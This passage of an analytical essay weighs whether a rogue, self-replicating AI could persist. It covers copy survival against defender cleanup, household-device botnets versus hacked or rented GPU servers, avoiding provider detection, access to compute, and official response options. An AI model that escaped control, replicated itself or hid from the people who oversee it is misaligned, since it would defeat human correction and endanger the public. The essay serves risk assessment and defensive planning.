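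Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they never have to show how the concept would become reality. That was a fair criticism of the September essay. The October study partly answers it by addressing the two usual objections, that models are too large to move and that they could not find enough computing power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was not persuaded. He said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis and that the study had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

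Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, even though the tests took place under controlled conditions. According to Geo News, he worried about a worm that can improvise ways into devices and thought that a system with no central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered the scenario reasonable to study after the summer's incidents but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said its likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

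Martin's and Li's claims are compatible, because Martin was talking about October 2026 and Li about what a more capable worm could do. They probably disagree about how soon small models will be able to carry out the whole process by themselves, and the tests so far can't settle that.

### The assumptions in order of effect

The table compares two plausible values for each assumption and gives the effect of switching between them. Some effects are numbers of copies and others are times or sizes, so the order is rough and the factors cannot be multiplied together.

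| Assumption | Values compared | Effect | Measured or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stored copy count as survival? | Yes or no | Decides the answer for published models | Judgement, a matter of definition |
| Does recruitment outpace removal? | A copy keeps its machine for 10 days or 4 | About 36,000 times as many copies after ten weeks | Lifetimes measured for botnets, not for AI; recruitment measured only in laboratories |
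| What hardware does it use? | One AI server or 500 household devices, for a 2 TB model | About 800 times as fast | Mostly measured |
| How large a model is capable enough? | 15 GB or 2 TB | About 130 times as much to move, store and load | Sizes measured; "capable enough" is judgement |
| How fast must it think? | A job finished in a day or in a month | Hardware can be 30 times as slow | Judgement |
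| How widely do defenders cooperate? | Everywhere or nowhere | About 7 times as many successors per copy | Mostly judgement |

#### Whether a stored copy counts

If survival only means that the weights still exist somewhere, every popular open-weight model already survives, and no improvement in monitoring or takedowns would change this.

The scenarios are about systems that act, so they require a running copy. But a stored copy still matters after a clean-up, because someone could restart the system from a file the defenders missed.

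#### Recruitment and removal

Suppose a population starts with 100 running copies, and each copy starts a new one every five days. If copies keep their machines for ten days on average, there are about 110,000 copies after ten weeks. If the average is four days, there are three. Changing how long copies keep their machines makes a larger difference than any other change in the table, because the effect compounds with every generation.

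This assumption also has the least direct evidence, since the recruitment rates come from laboratory tests and the lifetimes from botnets of tiny programs. Nobody has measured how long a language model would last on a stranger's GPU server. It might last months on a neglected machine, but only a few hours if the owner needs the GPUs.

The calculation also assumes that suitable machines never run out. If there were only 2,000, the growing population would fill them all in about a month, and after ten weeks it would have 2,000 copies, compared with three in the other case. A shortage of suitable machines limits how large a population can become but does not make the population die out.

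#### Hardware

A network of 500 household devices that take turns needs at least 25 seconds per token for a 2 TB model. Each chip in one of the latest eight-chip AI servers reads about 8 TB a second from its memory, so the server reads about 64 TB a second. Even if the model used all its weights for every token, the server could write up to 32 tokens a second. A 10,000-token text would take the server about five minutes, compared with 2.9 days for the household network.

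This assumption explains much of the disagreement in the public debate. Limits on household hardware are evidence against a botnet that runs large models. They are much weaker evidence against one that runs small models, and hardly any evidence against a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which the model would run on hacked AI servers.

A scenario can also combine weak devices with a few GPU hosts, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. The number of devices in such a network is a poor measure of how much inference it can run.

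#### Model size

Whether a system needs a 2 TB model or can manage with a 15 GB one depends on how capable it must be for its task. No model with 30 billion weights or fewer completed Zhou and Freeman's spreading test, even on a simplified network of open devices. Finding a new weakness that millions of devices share, as Kimwolf's operators needed to, may take a much stronger model. Earning money without attracting attention may take different skills.

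Model size is also the assumption that is changing fastest. Puri estimated from leaderboard scores that the size needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. If that continues, a job that needs a 2 TB model today will need a 15 GB one in a little over two years. The number of households with a suitable graphics card is unlikely to change as quickly. A scenario that fails today because the model is too large may therefore work in 2028, even if people's hardware does not change.

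Defenders also get better models, and theirs do not have to be small. A hidden system running on a gaming graphics card would face security teams using the strongest models available. It is uncertain how much this helps defenders, because software can find flaws faster than people repair them.

#### Speed of thought

A job that takes 100,000 tokens, which an agent might need to try a few hundred actions, would take the network of 500 household devices about 29 days. That is just fast enough if the job can wait a month, but almost 30 times too slow if it has to be finished within a day.

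How fast a system has to run depends partly on the other assumptions, because it needs more speed when people try harder to remove it. A system that only has to keep existing can run very slowly. If it also has to replace lost machines, it must capture each new one before too many of its existing ones disappear. Defenders also impose deadlines when they repair a flaw or seize a domain.

#### Cooperation among defenders

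Suppose copies last four days in networks with active defenders and 27 days elsewhere, which may be how long infections lasted on Torpig's machines. Each copy again starts a new one every five days, and new copies land at random. A copy then leaves an average of 5.4 successors if no network has active defenders, but only 0.8 if they all do, in which case the population dies out.

If nine machines in ten have active defenders, a copy stays on a machine for an average of 6.3 days and still leaves about 1.3 successors. The population starts to shrink only when defenders cover about 96 per cent of the suitable machines. Copies on a small number of networks where nobody responds can therefore sustain the whole population and keep reinfecting the other networks.

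But a small refuge can hold only a small population. If a tenth of 2,000 suitable servers have no active defenders, the refuge is 200 servers. Partial cooperation might reduce a hidden system to a nuisance without getting rid of it, much as happened with several old botnets.

### Renting instead of hiding

An AI system that rents its servers avoids most of these problems. It does not have to find a vulnerable machine or hide its use of the graphics card from the machine's owner. It also gets fast memory, fast connections between chips and a provider that wants the server to stay online.

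A provider may not know that it is renting hardware to an AI, but renting is not covert persistence in the strict sense. ABC News reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought a system could start by renting and then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

The amount of hardware a model needs then determines how much it costs to run. Lumelsky and Elbaz give a price of $3 to $4 an hour for an A100 GPU. At that price, the two GPUs that ran the largest model in Palisade's tests would cost about $140 to $190 a day. The 20 or more that Kimi K3 needs would cost at least $1,400 to $1,900 a day, or over $43,000 a month.

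These sums are small for a company but large for a petty criminal. The Smominru botnet mined $8,500 a day, enough to run about 50 copies of the smaller model or about five of Kimi K3. A system that stole a few million dollars could run a handful of copies for years without further income.

A renting population grows when each copy earns more than its rent. If a copy costs $170 a day and earns $340, it can pay for one more copy, which can do the same. If it earns $160, it has to cover the shortfall from savings and stops when they run out. Income divided by rent therefore determines whether this population grows, just as recruitment divided by removal does for a population on stolen machines. If smaller models or cheaper chips cut the rent by half, a system that was losing money might begin to grow.

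Defenders also have different tools against a renter, because a provider can check who its customers are and refuse suspicious payments as well as switch a server off. In 2025 Black and colleagues listed four main abilities that replication requires: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, installing them on new hardware and staying there for long periods. The models they tested could rent servers from cloud companies but had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better at both.

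Monitoring the activity itself is less promising, because a rented server running a language model around the clock looks like thousands of others. A provider would more likely notice a stolen payment card, a failed identity check, or a complaint from someone the customer had attacked. An AI system that paid its bills and did no visible harm could go unnoticed.

### Could rogue systems be shut out of the GPU supply?

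Renting makes access to GPUs the crucial question, and AI safety researchers have argued about it in public since 2024. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) wrote that the risk of autonomous replication received too little attention and that the world was approaching a point of no return. Segerie regarded openly published models as a severe threat and wanted a nonproliferation treaty before models could replicate by themselves.

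Critics of this view think an escaped system would be too weak to matter. It would have to work at the fringes of society and resist attempts to shut it down, with far fewer GPUs than the leading developers have. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as those developers improve their models. If it grew, it would spend more money and attract more attention. They also argue that governments could stop an AI from spending the proceeds of online crime on computing, even if they found it hard to stop the crimes.

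Defenders of the threat model accept that governments could probably keep rogue systems away from most GPUs, and that such systems would be unlikely to compete with well-funded companies. But they doubt that anyone could cut off the supply completely. Many suppliers in many countries sell or rent out GPUs, their identity checks vary, and nobody keeps a full record of who owns the chips already sold.

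Both sides could be right, because competing with a leading company takes far more hardware than surviving does. Suppose the world had ten million data-centre GPUs (an invented figure) and governments kept rogue systems away from 99.9 per cent of them. The remaining 10,000 could run about 500 copies of Kimi K3 or 5,000 copies of the largest model in Palisade's tests. That many GPUs would be negligible for a company trying to train the next leading model, but plenty for a system to keep running, write to people and break into computers.

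Events since 2024 have strengthened one argument on each side. Critics used to point out that serious harm would require expert hacking, which is harder than renting a server. That objection is weaker since July 2026, when agents broke into a real company. But Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. A copy that escaped with fixed weights would therefore fall behind sooner than it would have two years ago.

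The argument that a rogue system would become obsolete assumes that developers keep advancing quickly. If governments and companies agreed to slow down, as Amodei proposes, a rogue system might catch up. Critics answer that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also restrict rogue systems' access to computing. That seems right for large clusters, which are hard to hide. It is less clear for a few dozen rented servers, because inspectors can visit a company's offices and employees, and a rogue system has neither.

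### What official bodies and institutes have concluded

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, judged in early 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. The report came out before the Hugging Face attack and the year's replication experiments, and its claim that systems were improving has held up better than its claim that they lacked the necessary abilities.

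Gruetzemacher (2026), who adopts the Report's definition of loss of control, says there is much less research on what to do after an escape than on how to prevent one. He proposes a framework for containing a system, neutralising it, and preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident does less harm.

In a RAND study of the extreme case, a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, Vermeer examined three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none was a reliable solution. The explosion could provoke nuclear retaliation, and a complete shutdown of the internet would be close to impossible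 without devastating the economy.

The physical limits suggest that these options would also work very unevenly. Shutting down the internet, the most drastic option, would immediately stop a model split across household devices, because the devices have to exchange data to produce each token. But such a model is also the slowest kind of system. A copy on a single server would keep running but could no longer reach anyone outside its own network, and a stored copy would be unaffected.

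Vermeer deliberately left out more localised measures, which would come first in most of the situations that the evidence makes plausible. If a worm depends on five GPU hosts, defenders would disconnect those five machines. The global options only become relevant if a population has grown too large for any ordinary clean-up, which requires it to have recruited machines faster than defenders removed them for a long time.

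Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. Attribution would be difficult in practice because a botnet that an AI runs for itself could use the same model and servers, and exploit the same flaws, as one that a criminal or a foreign state runs with an AI's help.

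*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and design their systems to be secure from the start. For closed models, that advice applies before the weights have left the developer's servers, when file size helps defenders most.
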